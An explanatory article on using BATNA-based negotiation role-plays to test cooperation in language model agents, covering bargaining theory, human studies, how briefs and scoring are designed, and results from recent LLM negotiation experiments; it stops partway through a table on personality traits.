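# Negotiation role-play with a BATNA as a test of cooperation in language model agents

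## Alternatives, reservation values and the zone of possible agreement

A negotiation role-play with a BATNA is a test in which two or more language model agents bargain in text, each playing a part such as buyer, seller, recruiter or job candidate. A language model agent is an AI system that reads and writes text to carry out a task. Before the talks begin, each agent receives a role brief, a set of private instructions that sets out who it is, what it values and what happens if there is no deal. The BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is the best outcome a party can get if the negotiation ends without a deal.

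Researchers use these games to study whether agents can cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Because the BATNA is fixed in advance, anyone who has all the briefs can check whether a deal left every party better off than walking away, and whether such a deal was possible. The theory behind this check comes from much older research on human bargaining.

Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term BATNA in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a guide to negotiation. They argued that people negotiate to get something better than they could get otherwise, and should therefore judge an offer against that alternative. They thought this standard protects negotiators both from accepting terms that are too poor and from rejecting terms worth taking. *Let's Not Make a Deal* applies the idea to lawyers and their clients in 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement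 talks failed. It compares each side's last position with the eventual award. Litigants have to estimate what their alternative is worth while they bargain, because they don't learn the award until it is too late to settle.

Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, reduces the concept to a question to ask of any possible deal, "as compared to what?", and corrects some misreadings. A BATNA can be a negotiated deal with somebody else. It can also be unattractive. Negotiators sometimes complain of having "no BATNA", but refusing a deal always has some outcome, even if it is unemployment. The alternative can also lie within the same relationship. A sole supplier and its only customer will probably still be dealing with each other next month, so the real alternative to signing today may be to keep talking. Alternatives also change during the talks, and a negotiator may refuse an offer just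 to get a better one or to gain time to find another bidder.

A typical role-play leaves out most of this. The brief gives the alternative as a price or a number of points, and the game ends when the talks stop.

The reservation value is the worst terms a party should accept, and the value of the party's BATNA sets it. If a buyer could get the same item across town for 85 plus 5 for delivery, the BATNA is a course of action (buying across town) and the reservation value is a number (90). If the alternative is uncertain, Sebenius advises taking its expected value, so a seller with an even chance of getting 60 or 80 elsewhere should accept no less than 70, assuming the seller does not mind the risk.

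The value of deal x to party i is vᵢ(x), and the value of that party's BATNA is bᵢ.

- Surplus of party i = vᵢ(x) − bᵢ, what the deal gives it beyond its BATNA.
- Joint surplus = the sum of vᵢ(x) − bᵢ over all parties.
- Zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) = all deals x for which vᵢ(x) > bᵢ for every party i.

The ZOPA may be empty.

### One issue: a price

Suppose a buyer can buy elsewhere at 90 and a seller can sell elsewhere at 70. The buyer gains from any price below 90 and the seller from any price above 70, so the ZOPA runs from 70 to 90. At exactly 70 or 90, one party is indifferent. A price of 78 gives the buyer a surplus of 12 and the seller 8, while a price of 85 gives them 5 and 15.

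The joint surplus is 20 in both cases, because the price p cancels out: (90 − p) + (p − 70) = 20. This makes it a single-issue negotiation in the strict sense, since the parties bargain only over price and whatever one side gains from a change in price, the other loses.

Because the price cancels out of the joint surplus, a scorer has to check each party's surplus separately to see whether both had reason to sign. At a price of 95, the joint surplus is still 20, but the buyer is 5 worse off than if the talks had failed.

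Now suppose a rival customer offers the seller 95. The seller needs more than 95 and the buyer should not go above 90, so the ZOPA is empty. A compromise price of 92 would leave the buyer 2 worse off and the seller 3 worse off than walking away. The joint surplus is −5 at every price, so the correct result is an impasse, meaning that the talks end without a deal.

Nothing so far explains why the parties should settle at 78 rather than 85. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a mathematical answer. He represented each possible agreement by the pair of utilities it gives the two bargainers, and set both utilities to zero for the outcome in which they do not cooperate. Game theorists came to call this outcome the disagreement point, and the BATNA is its counterpart in practical negotiation. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states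 the same problem as a set of feasible payoffs and a "status quo" point, which is what the players get if they don't agree.

Nash then listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. There should be no other feasible deal that both bargainers prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the choice, and neither should rescaling a player's utilities, a requirement that Roth spells out. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, (v₁ − b₁)(v₂ − b₂).

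In the price example, the product of the two sides' gains is (90 − p)(p − 70), assuming that money measures each side's utility. The product is 96 at a price of 78 and peaks at 100 when the price is 80, where each side gains 10. Nash's solution gives equal profits whenever the bargainers can transfer money to each other. The rule is a benchmark for fair division, and a deal at 78 is just as rational as one at 80.

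Roth later showed that Nash's other conditions still lead to his rule if the efficiency requirement is replaced with individual rationality, here the condition that each player must end up with more than the status quo. This theorem is about rules for choosing among deals, so it does not imply that any particular deal above both BATNAs is efficient.

Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. In the role-play, each agent's brief is private, so the agents have to discover what the other side values. Private information can keep even rational parties from reaching a deal that both would prefer to no agreement.

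### Two issues: a trade

A multi-issue negotiation covers several terms at once, and trades between them can benefit both sides. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter have to settle a salary and a start date. For the candidate, winning on salary is worth 70 points and winning on the start date is worth 30. For the recruiter, salary is worth 30 and the start date is worth 70. If each issue can go to one side or be split evenly, there are nine possible contracts. The candidate's points come first in each cell.

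| | Start date suits candidate | Start date split | Start date suits recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary suits candidate | 100, 0 | 85, 35 | 70, 70 |
| Salary split | 65, 15 | 50, 50 | 35, 85 |
| Salary suits recruiter | 30, 30 | 15, 65 | 0, 100 |

The obvious compromise is to split both issues, which gives each side 50 points. If the candidate instead gets the salary they want and the recruiter gets the start date they want, each side gets 70. Negotiation researchers call such a trade logrolling. It can be hard to find because neither party can see the other's points, and a recruiter who assumes that the candidate cares most about the start date will not think to offer it.

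If both BATNAs are worth 60, each side would lose 10 by accepting the compromise. Of the nine contracts, only the trade leaves both parties better off than walking away, though with finer divisions of salary and start date, some partial trades close to it would also work. If both BATNAs are worth 40, the compromise and the trade are both acceptable, with joint surpluses of 20 and 60. If both are worth 75, no contract is acceptable to both sides, because the best available total is 140 and the two BATNAs add up to 150.

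The same 50–50 contract is therefore a mistake when both BATNAs are 60, and passable but wasteful when both are 40. The size of the BATNAs also affects how much we can infer from a deal. With BATNAs of 40, the agents could agree without discovering that their priorities differ. With BATNAs of 60, a deal means that either they found the trade or at least one of them accepted less than its alternative was worth.

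Nash's paper contains a barter example of the same kind. Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Adding these gains into a joint surplus of 17 would be meaningless, because Nash's utility scales have no common unit. Points in a role-play have a common unit only because the designer has declared that a point counts the same for both sides.

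### How people use their alternatives

If a better alternative protects a negotiator from bad terms, it should also affect the terms they agree to. Pinkley, Neale and Bennett tested this in *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation* (1994) by giving negotiators a BATNA worth 4,500 points, 2,200 points or nothing. Settling every issue at its midpoint was worth 2,400 points, so a negotiator with the 2,200-point BATNA had little to gain from that compromise, and one with the 4,500-point BATNA would have been far better off refusing it.

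*Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations* (Wong, 2015) reports that pairs with unequal BATNAs in the experiment reached more efficient agreements than pairs with equal ones. Wong points out a problem with a later study by Pinkley that also used the 4,500-point alternative. A negotiator with that alternative has to find trades across issues, because the compromise is worth less than no deal, as in the job example with BATNAs of 60. It is therefore hard to tell whether the inequality or the high threshold made agreements more efficient. Other researchers varied power in different ways and found that equal pairs did better.

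Wong's own experiment paired 224 students in London as employers and employees to negotiate a job contract face to face for up to 30 minutes. They were paid according to the points they earned. The contract had six issues. Salary was purely distributive, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Both sides wanted the same starting date, and the remaining four issues allowed two trades. Meeting in the middle gave each side 6,400 points, or 12,800 together, while the best contract gave 18,800 together. Employers had a BATNA of 6,000 points and employees one of 1,200, so the compromise was better for both sides than no deal. Wong varied who knew the other side's BATNA, with 28 pairs in each condition.

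| Who knew the other side's BATNA | Employer's share of the bargaining surplus | Average joint points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.5% | 16,929 |
| Employer only | 53.9% | 16,086 |
| Employee only | 51.6% | 17,964 |
| Both | 54.8% | 15,789 |

When neither side knew the other's alternative, employers got slightly less than half, even though their own alternative was much better. In a questionnaire before the talks, employers, whose alternative was worth 6,000, guessed on average that the employee's was worth 5,690. Employees, whose alternative was worth 1,200, guessed that the employer's was worth 1,375. Both sides assumed that the other was in roughly their own position, which suggests that employers did not press their advantage because they did not know they had it. This may help explain why findings in the literature are mixed. Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky, in *Alternatives to having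 a batna in dyadic negotiation*, report that negotiators with a BATNA get better individual outcomes and a larger share than those without, while Pinkley's later study found no such benefit for strong negotiators who were unaware of their advantage.

The joint results are more surprising. Pairs did best when only the employee, the weaker side, knew the facts, and worst when the employer knew them, whether or not the employee did too. Average totals differed by more than 2,000 points between two games that had identical payoffs and BATNAs and differed only in who had seen the numbers. Wong conjectures that informed employers
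concentrated on claiming a larger share and stopped looking for trades, while informed employees looked harder for contracts good enough to keep the employer from walking away. The experiment measured outcomes, not the reasoning behind them, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Agreeing when walking away is better

In theory, negotiators should not sign a deal when the ZOPA is empty, but people often do. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson studied this in *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010), later published as *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (2014). They used a real-estate negotiation in which no price or package could satisfy both sides, so the best course was to declare an impasse. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely to do so than people negotiating alone, and adding a single teammate was enough to make the difference.

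Cohen and colleagues considered two causes. One is poor judgment, meaning that negotiators fail to work out that the parties' interests are incompatible. The second experiment supports this, because the role that demanded the most information processing benefited most from a teammate. The other cause is a wish to be liked. People negotiating alone came across as more agreeable than teams did, and agreeable behaviour was associated with a higher chance of a deal.

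Robin Pinkley, Ece Tuncel, Alexandra Mislin and Selin Kesebir then tried to remove both causes at once. According to SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015), participants could see the exact payoff of each choice, and their counterpart was a stranger they would never meet. In one experiment, participants made nine choices between an option that gave them less than their counterpart and an option that gave them more. Some saw the worse option labeled "Agreement" and the better one labeled "Impasse", while others saw "Option A" and "Option B". According to Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Mistakes*, the first group picked the worse option 24.55 percent of the time and the second group 3.99 percent.

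Most choices were sensible even with the loaded labels. But wording alone made a sixfold difference, and people who write role briefs could introduce the same effect by accident, because words like "agreement" and "impasse" come naturally there.

The same team also had MBA students bargain face to face, with course grades depending on the result. In about 75 percent of the pairs that reached a deal, one party had agreed to terms against its own economic interest. The published paper, *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, describes such deals as worse than the negotiator's best alternative. In a further experiment, the urge to avoid an impasse was stronger than the attraction of agreement.

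Some of the pressure to agree comes from the exercises themselves. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 words indicating agreement and 232 indicating impasse, even though their list contained more search terms for impasse. Some exercises ask participants to record their deal on a form with no space to record an impasse. Others leave participants much worse off if they fail to agree. The ZOPA also tends to be wide. According to the review, it is 72 to 100 percent in some widely used exercises, compared with around 5 percent in real car purchases. Impasse is common in real negotiations. Respondents to the review's own survey said that 29 percent of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement, and the figure was 55 percent among 25 million negotiations on eBay.

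## How a negotiation role-play is set up and scored

A role-play for language models can put the same pressure on agents to reach a deal. Its designer must decide what to tell each agent, when the talks end and what counts as a deal. Small differences in these choices can change what a success rate means.

### Writing the briefs

A designer starts with a scenario, which consists of the public problem and each party's private payoffs and BATNA. An episode is one run of the talks under that scenario. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), an experiment on bargaining among five parties, feasibility belongs to the scenario. A package is feasible if it clears the threshold of every honest party, even if the agents never find it. (The fifth party secretly wants to prevent any agreement, so its threshold does not count.)

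The designer then turns the payoffs into role briefs. Here is a short invented pair, starting with the buyer's:

> You run a café and want to buy an espresso machine from a restaurant that is closing. A dealer has offered you the same model for €2,100, delivery included, and will hold the offer until tonight. If you and the restaurant do not agree on a price, you will buy from the dealer. Pay as little as you can. The restaurant's owner does not know about the dealer.

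The seller's brief might read:

> You are closing your restaurant and want to sell its espresso machine to a café. An auction house will collect the machine and pay you €1,700. If you and the café do not agree on a price, you will sell to the auction house. Get as much as you can. The café's owner does not know about the auction house.

The buyer's reservation value is €2,100 and the seller's is €1,700, so the ZOPA lies between those prices and any deal inside it creates a joint surplus of €400. If the designer raises the auction house's price to €2,300, the ZOPA disappears. The buyer's brief doesn't change, so the buyer has to find out during the talks whether a deal is possible.

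Many designers leave out the alternative and write only a limit, such as "do not pay more than €2,100". *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) sets limits of $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent a reservation value and fixes the outside option at zero. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each side's BATNA as a payoff it receives if the talks fail.

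A buyer who pays €2,200 ends up €100 worse off than if they hadn't signed, whether the €2,100 limit came from a dealer's price or from a rule. But breaking a bare limit means disobeying an instruction, while ignoring the dealer means failing to compare two prices. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that the two overlap in their game, where accepting a loss-making price is also a failure to follow the prompt. A low rate of such deals could therefore come from obedience alone.

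When the parties bargain over several issues, each brief contains a private score for every option and a threshold for the total. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a party can score at most 100, and honest parties have thresholds between 60 and 70. Only 8 to 10 packages in each scenario satisfy all of them. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) uses a software purchase with five issues, including the number of seats, the unit price and the level of support. The issues combine into 1,440 possible contracts, few enough for a program to check every one against both thresholds.

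Lee makes the game harder by raising the thresholds, which takes the ZOPA from wide to narrow to empty, while keeping the preferences statistically the same. If agents do worse when the ZOPA is narrow, this control lets the designer rule out a different pattern of preferences as the cause.

In price games, designers can draw the limits at random. Bergemann and colleagues use items from Craigslist and Amazon that have a historical price range. They set the seller's limit between 60 and 90 percent of the lowest past price, and the buyer's between 40 percent of the lowest price and slightly above the highest. For a hair dryer that had cost between $365.49 and $429.99, the seller's limit falls between about $219 and $329 and the buyer's between about $146 and $436. A deal is possible in about 65 percent of draws.

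### Turns, deadlines and binding offers

Which side speaks first can affect the outcome. In the game by Bergemann and colleagues, the seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. The seller took 67.7 percent of the surplus when OpenAI's o3 played both roles, and 51.5 percent when DeepSeek-V3 did. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, likewise found that opening offers shaped final agreements more than the parties' priorities did. A designer can balance this effect by letting each side open half the episodes.

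If the parties reach the round limit without a deal, each gets its BATNA, just as if one of them had walked out. A tight limit can therefore produce impasses that a few more messages would have avoided. Lee ends every message with a reminder of the turns left and of the words for accepting an offer, declaring an impasse and confirming one, because agents writing in ordinary English otherwise forgot them.

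The designer also has to decide when an offer becomes binding. A program can search the conversation for a word such as "ACCEPT". It can have both agents fill in the final terms separately and check that the two versions match, as Zhu and colleagues do. Or it can require agents to make and accept offers through separate commands, so that nothing they say in the conversation commits them.

At the end of each episode, the program should save the final terms (if any), both payoffs, how the episode ended, the full transcript and that episode's private values. Without the private values, nobody can later work out what a deal was worth.

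### Five possible results

An episode can end in five ways, shown here with the espresso machine example. The buyer's alternative costs €2,100 in every case. The last column gives Lee's labels.

| Result | Seller's alternative | What the agents do | Lee's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agreement | €1,700 | Sign at €1,900 | correct |
| Agreement below someone's BATNA | €1,700 | Sign at €2,200 | error_below_reservation |
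| Impasse despite a non-empty ZOPA | €1,700 | Do not sign | search_failure |
| False agreement | €2,300 | Sign at €2,200 | error_empty |
| Correct impasse | €2,300 | Do not sign | correct, or search_failure if time runs out |

In every false agreement, at least one party agreed to a deal worse than its own alternative. An agent can avoid this mistake by refusing any such deal, which requires no knowledge of the other side. When agents miss a possible deal, it is harder to tell who was at fault. The buyer may have offered too little, the seller may have asked too much, or both may have been reasonable and run out of turns.

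Scorers also need a rule for ties. If both sides' alternatives are worth €2,100, a sale at that price leaves neither side better or worse off. Bergemann and colleagues count such a case as feasible, while Zhang and colleagues count it as neither feasible nor infeasible.

The scoring choice matters more in the last row of the table, where no deal is possible and the agents talk until the turn limit. They have avoided a bad deal but have not recognised that the talks were hopeless. Lee counts this as a failure to search well within the available turns, while a scorer who looks only at payoffs would count it as correct.

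Lee studied whether agents from different organisations save money by switching from English to a compressed notation, and used the outcome classes to check whether the switch worsened their decisions. In the English baseline, 360 episodes produced 80 correct results, 274 search failures, 3 false agreements and 3 agreements that broke a limit although a valid deal existed. The agents almost never signed a bad deal, mostly because they signed few deals of any kind. Of the search failures, 102 were declared impasses in feasible episodes, and in the other 172 the turns ran out.

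An episode can count as correct without ending in agreement. In Lee's main pairing, a small OpenAI model against a small Google one, only 1 of 118 English episodes ended in agreement. Another 65 ended in a declared impasse. A deal was feasible in 39 of those, so only the other 26 impasses were correct. The pair therefore had at most 27 correct results, and 26 of them came from impasses. Lee warns against ranking conditions by the number of correct results.

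When the same two models first had to agree on a shorthand, they did so in 121 of 135 episodes but settled the purchase in only 9. Lee reports that 28.1 percent of the results, or 38 episodes, were correct. Of those, 36 were impasses in infeasible episodes, and the other 2 were the only valid agreements among the 9 deals. The overall percentage therefore doesn't show how rarely the models reached a valid agreement. These were small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the figures are weak evidence of what stronger agents can do.

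### From results to rates

Three rates summarise the five results:

- Deal rate = all agreements ÷ all episodes.
- Valid-agreement rate = valid agreements ÷ feasible episodes.
- Correct-outcome rate = (valid agreements + correct impasses) ÷ all episodes.

Suppose a test has 60 feasible and 40 infeasible episodes. Agents that always agree have a deal rate of 100 percent, but their correct-outcome rate is at most 60 percent because all 40 deals in the infeasible episodes are false agreements. The correct-outcome rate is lower if any of the other 60 deals break a limit. Agents that never agree have a deal rate of 0 percent and a correct-outcome rate of 40 percent.

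Two more realistic examples are an eager pair and a selective pair, which each make 48 valid agreements. In the other 12 episodes where a deal is possible, the eager pair signs 6 deals below someone's BATNA and misses 6 deals, while the selective pair misses all 12. In the infeasible episodes, the eager pair makes 26 false agreements and walks away 14 times, while the selective pair makes 2 false agreements and walks away 38 times.

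| Agents | Deal rate | Valid-agreement rate | Correct-outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 100% | at most 100% | at most 60% |
| Never agree | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Eager pair | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Selective pair | 50% | 80% | 86% |

The eager pair closed far more deals than the other pair but did worse. Both pairs found the same number of good deals, and the difference in their results came almost entirely from what they did when no good deal existed. A perfect pair would have a deal rate of exactly 60 percent, so a higher rate would be a warning sign in this test.

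The correct-outcome rate also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of feasible and infeasible episodes. If 90 of the 100 episodes were feasible, agents that always agree could score 90 percent. One remedy is to average the valid-agreement rate with the share of infeasible episodes that end in a correct impasse. Whatever the mix, agents that always agree then score at most 50 percent, and agents that never agree score exactly 50. The eager pair scores 57.5 and the selective pair 87.5. Reporting the two rates separately is even simpler, as Zhang and colleagues do with agreement in feasible and infeasible episodes.

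In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models playing customer and supplier reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, a deal rate of 98.1 percent, but 15.1 percent of the time agents accepted deals that made them worse off.

Even a valid deal can lose value through delay, which none of these rates measure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports agreement in 98.9 percent of cases. The agents realised 95.4 percent of the available surplus but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark. Once the study accounted for the delay, the agents kept 66.2 percent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 percent for the benchmark.

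### When the record is wrong

All these formulas assume that the program has correctly identified whether the agents made a deal, which can be unclear in free conversation. Suppose the restaurant owner writes, "I couldn't go below €1,950 even if you collected it today." That could be an offer, a claim about the owner's limit or a bluff. If the café owner answers, "That should work, let me check with my partner," a person might be unsure whether the machine is sold, but a program that looks for keywords still has to record either a deal or no deal.

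Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, asked two agents to divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference, so the best division gave each agent all of its favourite good. In the unstructured condition, the agents exchanged messages, and a program searched these for an acceptance and a set of numbers.

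An early version of the program recorded a success rate of 70 percent for a small Llama model. After fixing how it detected acceptances, Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 new episodes, and the program recorded 27 agreements, or 90 percent. They then read the three failures in full and found that the program had missed two real agreements. In one, the agents had clearly settled on a division but never used the word "ACCEPT". In the other, an agent had used the word on the same line as the numbers, but the program expected it on its own line.

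The third case was less clear. An agent added "ACCEPT" to its own new proposal and wrote the numbers in a form that the program could not read. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this to model confusion and a format mismatch. Counting the two missed agreements as successes gives 29 out of 30, or about 97 percent.

This changes the experiment's conclusion. Agents that had to send offers in a fixed format reached agreement every time. The format seemed to add 30 percentage points compared with the original rate of 70 percent, but it adds about three compared with the audited rate, or one episode in a sample of 30. Some of the rise from 70 to 90 percent may be chance, since the second figure came from new conversations, but the transcripts clearly show the two missed agreements.

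Albayaydh and Zhao read only the recorded failures, so their audit could raise the success rate but never lower it. A program can record a deal where none exists, and a looser search for the word "ACCEPT" might have done that with the third case. The researchers also did not save which private values applied in each episode, so they could not calculate how good the two recovered deals were.

Free text can still produce accurate records. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a manual check showed that the parser had read every final agreement correctly. Without such a check, ideally on a sample of both deals and impasses, readers can't tell whether a parser is accurate.

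### Offers as tool calls

Bergemann and colleagues separate talk from action by having agents act through tool calls, which are commands that a program can execute. One command makes an offer at a stated price, and another accepts or rejects an offer. A third sends an ordinary message, which has no effect on the deal whatever it contains. An agent can also look up past prices, pass the turn, or quit, which ends the episode immediately with a payoff of zero for both sides. The program therefore has an exact record of every offer and acceptance.

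In one example, a seller with a limit of $900 asks $1,400 for a used laptop. The buyer, whose limit is $1,200, complains about the price and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050 and the seller accepts, so each side gains $150. In a second example, the limits are $1,100 for the seller and $850 for the buyer. Each side eventually tells the other its limit, and the buyer quits.

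The prompt forbids agents from making deals at a loss, gives them a step-by-step check to make before each decision, and offers bargaining tactics and advice on leaving firmly. The results therefore show how models negotiate under detailed instructions, and a brief like the café owner's might produce more mistakes.

The main experiment tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all from 2025 and since superseded. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 400 feasible and 200 infeasible listings, for a total of 15,000 episodes.

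Bergemann and colleagues motivate the experiment by stating that frontier models accept loss-making deals and fail to walk away when no gains from trade exist. They cite earlier studies for this. Their own models did both things, but rarely. In feasible episodes, every model broke its own limit less than 1 percent of the time. In infeasible ones, buyers did so at most 0.4 percent of the time and sellers at most 2.3 percent. The averages conceal one striking exception, which appears when o3 is the buyer:

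| Seller | Sold at a loss in infeasible episodes, average over all buyers | Same, with o3 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in an average of 2.3 percent of episodes across five buyers, which matches a rate of 11.5 percent against o3 and zero against the others. The averages for both Gemini models fit the same pattern. When the rates are converted into episode counts, o3 was the buyer in 50 of the 55 loss-making sales in the infeasible group. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this concentration to o3's strength as an opponent, which lets it press weaker sellers into bad deals. They attribute the overall gap between buyers and sellers to a general difficulty with the seller's role. But without the episodes in which o3 was the buyer, that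 gap disappears, as sellers made 5 loss-making sales and buyers made 7 loss-making purchases. Most of these sellers would have made no loss-making sales in a test that paired them only with milder opponents.

The deal rate in the pooled results can also be misleading. Agents reached a deal in about 63 percent of all 15,000 episodes, which sounds mediocre but is close to the best possible rate of 66.7 percent, since only two-thirds of the episodes were feasible. They agreed in 93.9 percent of feasible episodes and in little more than 1 percent of infeasible ones.

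It is less clear whether the models knew when to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues count any episode without a deal as free of violations, even if the agents used up all ten rounds. Lee would have scored such an episode as a search failure if it was infeasible. The low violation rates show that models rarely signed when they should not have, but they don't measure how often models recognised that they should walk away and did so.

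Conceding more did not guarantee more deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up the largest share of its remaining surplus in each round, yet it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4 percent, and kept only 24.3 percent of the surplus when it agreed. The buyer that conceded most slowly, o3, agreed in 98 percent of feasible episodes and kept 47.2 percent. This is only a correlation across five models, which also differ in general ability and many other ways, but it is some evidence against treating soft bargaining as a sign that an agent is good at reaching agreements.

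Bergemann and colleagues also used the game to train two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then practised against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward. One component of the reward was the model's share of the surplus from a deal. This component was zero if the model walked away or accepted a loss.

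Imitation training made the larger model more selective as a seller. Against GPT-4.1, its share of the surplus rose from 39 to 58 percent, but its deal rate in feasible episodes fell from 97 to 49 percent. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes, raising the deal rate to 99 percent and lowering the surplus share to 40 percent. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was also tested as a seller in infeasible episodes against o3-mini, which it had not trained with. It signed loss-making deals 4 percent of the time before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model's rate was at or below 0.25 percent at all three stages.

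Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward, which was equally low for a correct impasse and a loss-making deal. Training on such a score encourages a model to close deals but doesn't directly teach it to refuse bad ones. They propose an explicit penalty for accepting a deal beyond the model's limit, so that doing so would score lower than reaching no deal.

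## An experiment on telling agents to cooperate

A designer can make an agent more willing to close deals, without retraining it, by adding a sentence to its role brief that tells it to cooperate. In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) tested how much difference such an instruction makes. People develop habits of cooperation, and language models might pick up similar habits from instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. Jiang and Akçakır argue that most earlier studies could not show whether models do so, because those studies either examined only cooperative language or told the models to cooperate.

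Jiang and Akçakır had agents play negotiation role-plays with a BATNA, explicitly telling them to cooperate in some runs but not in others. Without the instruction, the success rate was 50–80 percent lower than with it, and 50–60 percent lower than the human performance reported in past studies. They also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly by giving the agents personality traits. Agreeableness had a marginal effect, and the other traits had no systematic effect. They conclude that agents still need explicit instructions if they are to negotiate roughly as people do.

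The Cognitive Science Society published this work as a one-page abstract in its proceedings, and UCLA's profile of Joyce Yanru Jiang lists a workshop paper with the same title. The abstract omits the models, the scenarios, the number of runs, the wording of the instruction, the definition of success and the human studies used for comparison. The conference was in August 2025, so newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

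### Two readings of "50 percent lower"

The abstract does not specify whether "50 percent lower" means that the rate halved or that it dropped by 50 percentage points. The table shows what each reading implies for agents without the instruction, depending on how often the instructed agents succeeded.

| Success with the instruction | Without it, if the fall is relative | Without it, if the fall is in percentage points |
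|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| 90% | 18–45% | 10–40% |
| 80% | 16–40% | 0–30% |
| 60% | 12–30% | at most 10% |

The two readings give the same result only if instructed agents always succeed. In the last row, a fall of 80 points is impossible, so under the percentage-point reading, the success rate must have been at least 80 percent in whichever instructed condition produced the largest fall. The relative reading would also allow success rates of 10 percent with the instruction and 2 percent without it, which would mean the instruction left the problem mostly unsolved.

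The human comparison has the same ambiguity. If uninstructed agents succeeded 20 percent of the time and both falls are relative, the human rate would be 40 to 50 percent and the instructed agents' rate 40 to 100 percent. Telling agents to cooperate could therefore have raised their success rate to the human level or far above it. If success means any agreement at all, a rate far above the human one might not be an improvement.

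### What an instruction to cooperate can change

The café owner wants an espresso machine and can buy one from a dealer for €2,100. A designer could add "Look for a price that suits you both" to the brief, or "Make sure you reach a deal." Both sound cooperative, but the first lets the café owner go to the dealer if the restaurant wants too much, while the second pushes the café owner to pay more than €2,100 if a deal requires it.

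This matters for the size of the effect. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 episodes are feasible, and every deal in those 60 is valid.

| | Valid agreements | False agreements | Correct impasses | Deal rate | Correct-outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 24 | 2 | 38 | 26% | 62% |
| With the instruction | 48 | 30 | 10 | 78% | 58% |

The deal rate is 67 percent (52 percentage points) lower without the instruction, so the drop falls within Jiang and Akçakır's range whether they meant percent or percentage points. Yet the agents without the instruction made slightly better decisions overall. The instruction doubled the number of valid agreements, which is a gain in cooperation, but it also led the agents to sign 28 more deals they should have refused. If Jiang and Akçakır used only feasible scenarios and counted only valid agreements, their result is much stronger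 evidence that uninstructed agents miss opportunities to cooperate.

The human benchmark also depends on the exercise. Schweinsberg and colleagues found that some widely used negotiation exercises have a very wide ZOPA, which makes agreement easy for people. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same payoffs, time and instruction.

Other work suggests the opposite. *Talking terms*, a study of supply chain bargaining, compared language model agents with human results from a benchmark study and found the agents more inclined to agree. This made the supply chain more efficient but may have left the gains less equally shared. Many later models, including those that Bergemann and colleagues tested, also reach deals in most episodes where a deal is feasible. It is therefore hard to generalize Jiang and Akçakır's result to uninstructed agents as a whole.

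### Personality as an indirect instruction

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness runs from antagonistic to cooperative, so it is the obvious trait to use to encourage an agent to cooperate without asking it to. Researchers usually give an agent a trait by putting a list of adjectives in its prompt.

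In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) had a GPT-4 buyer and a GPT-4 seller haggle over 60 items from Craigslist in 1,499 conversations. Each agent was given a random level of each of five personality traits, expressed through 15 adjectives such as "very trustful" or "a bit messy". The seller knew its listing price and the buyer knew the price it hoped to pay. They had up to 20 rounds, and failing to agree by then counted as failure.

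The table gives rank correlations with agreeableness, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| | Seller's agreeableness | Buyer's agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| That agent's own utility | −0.262 | −0.056 |
| Its concession rate | 0.261 | 0.051 |
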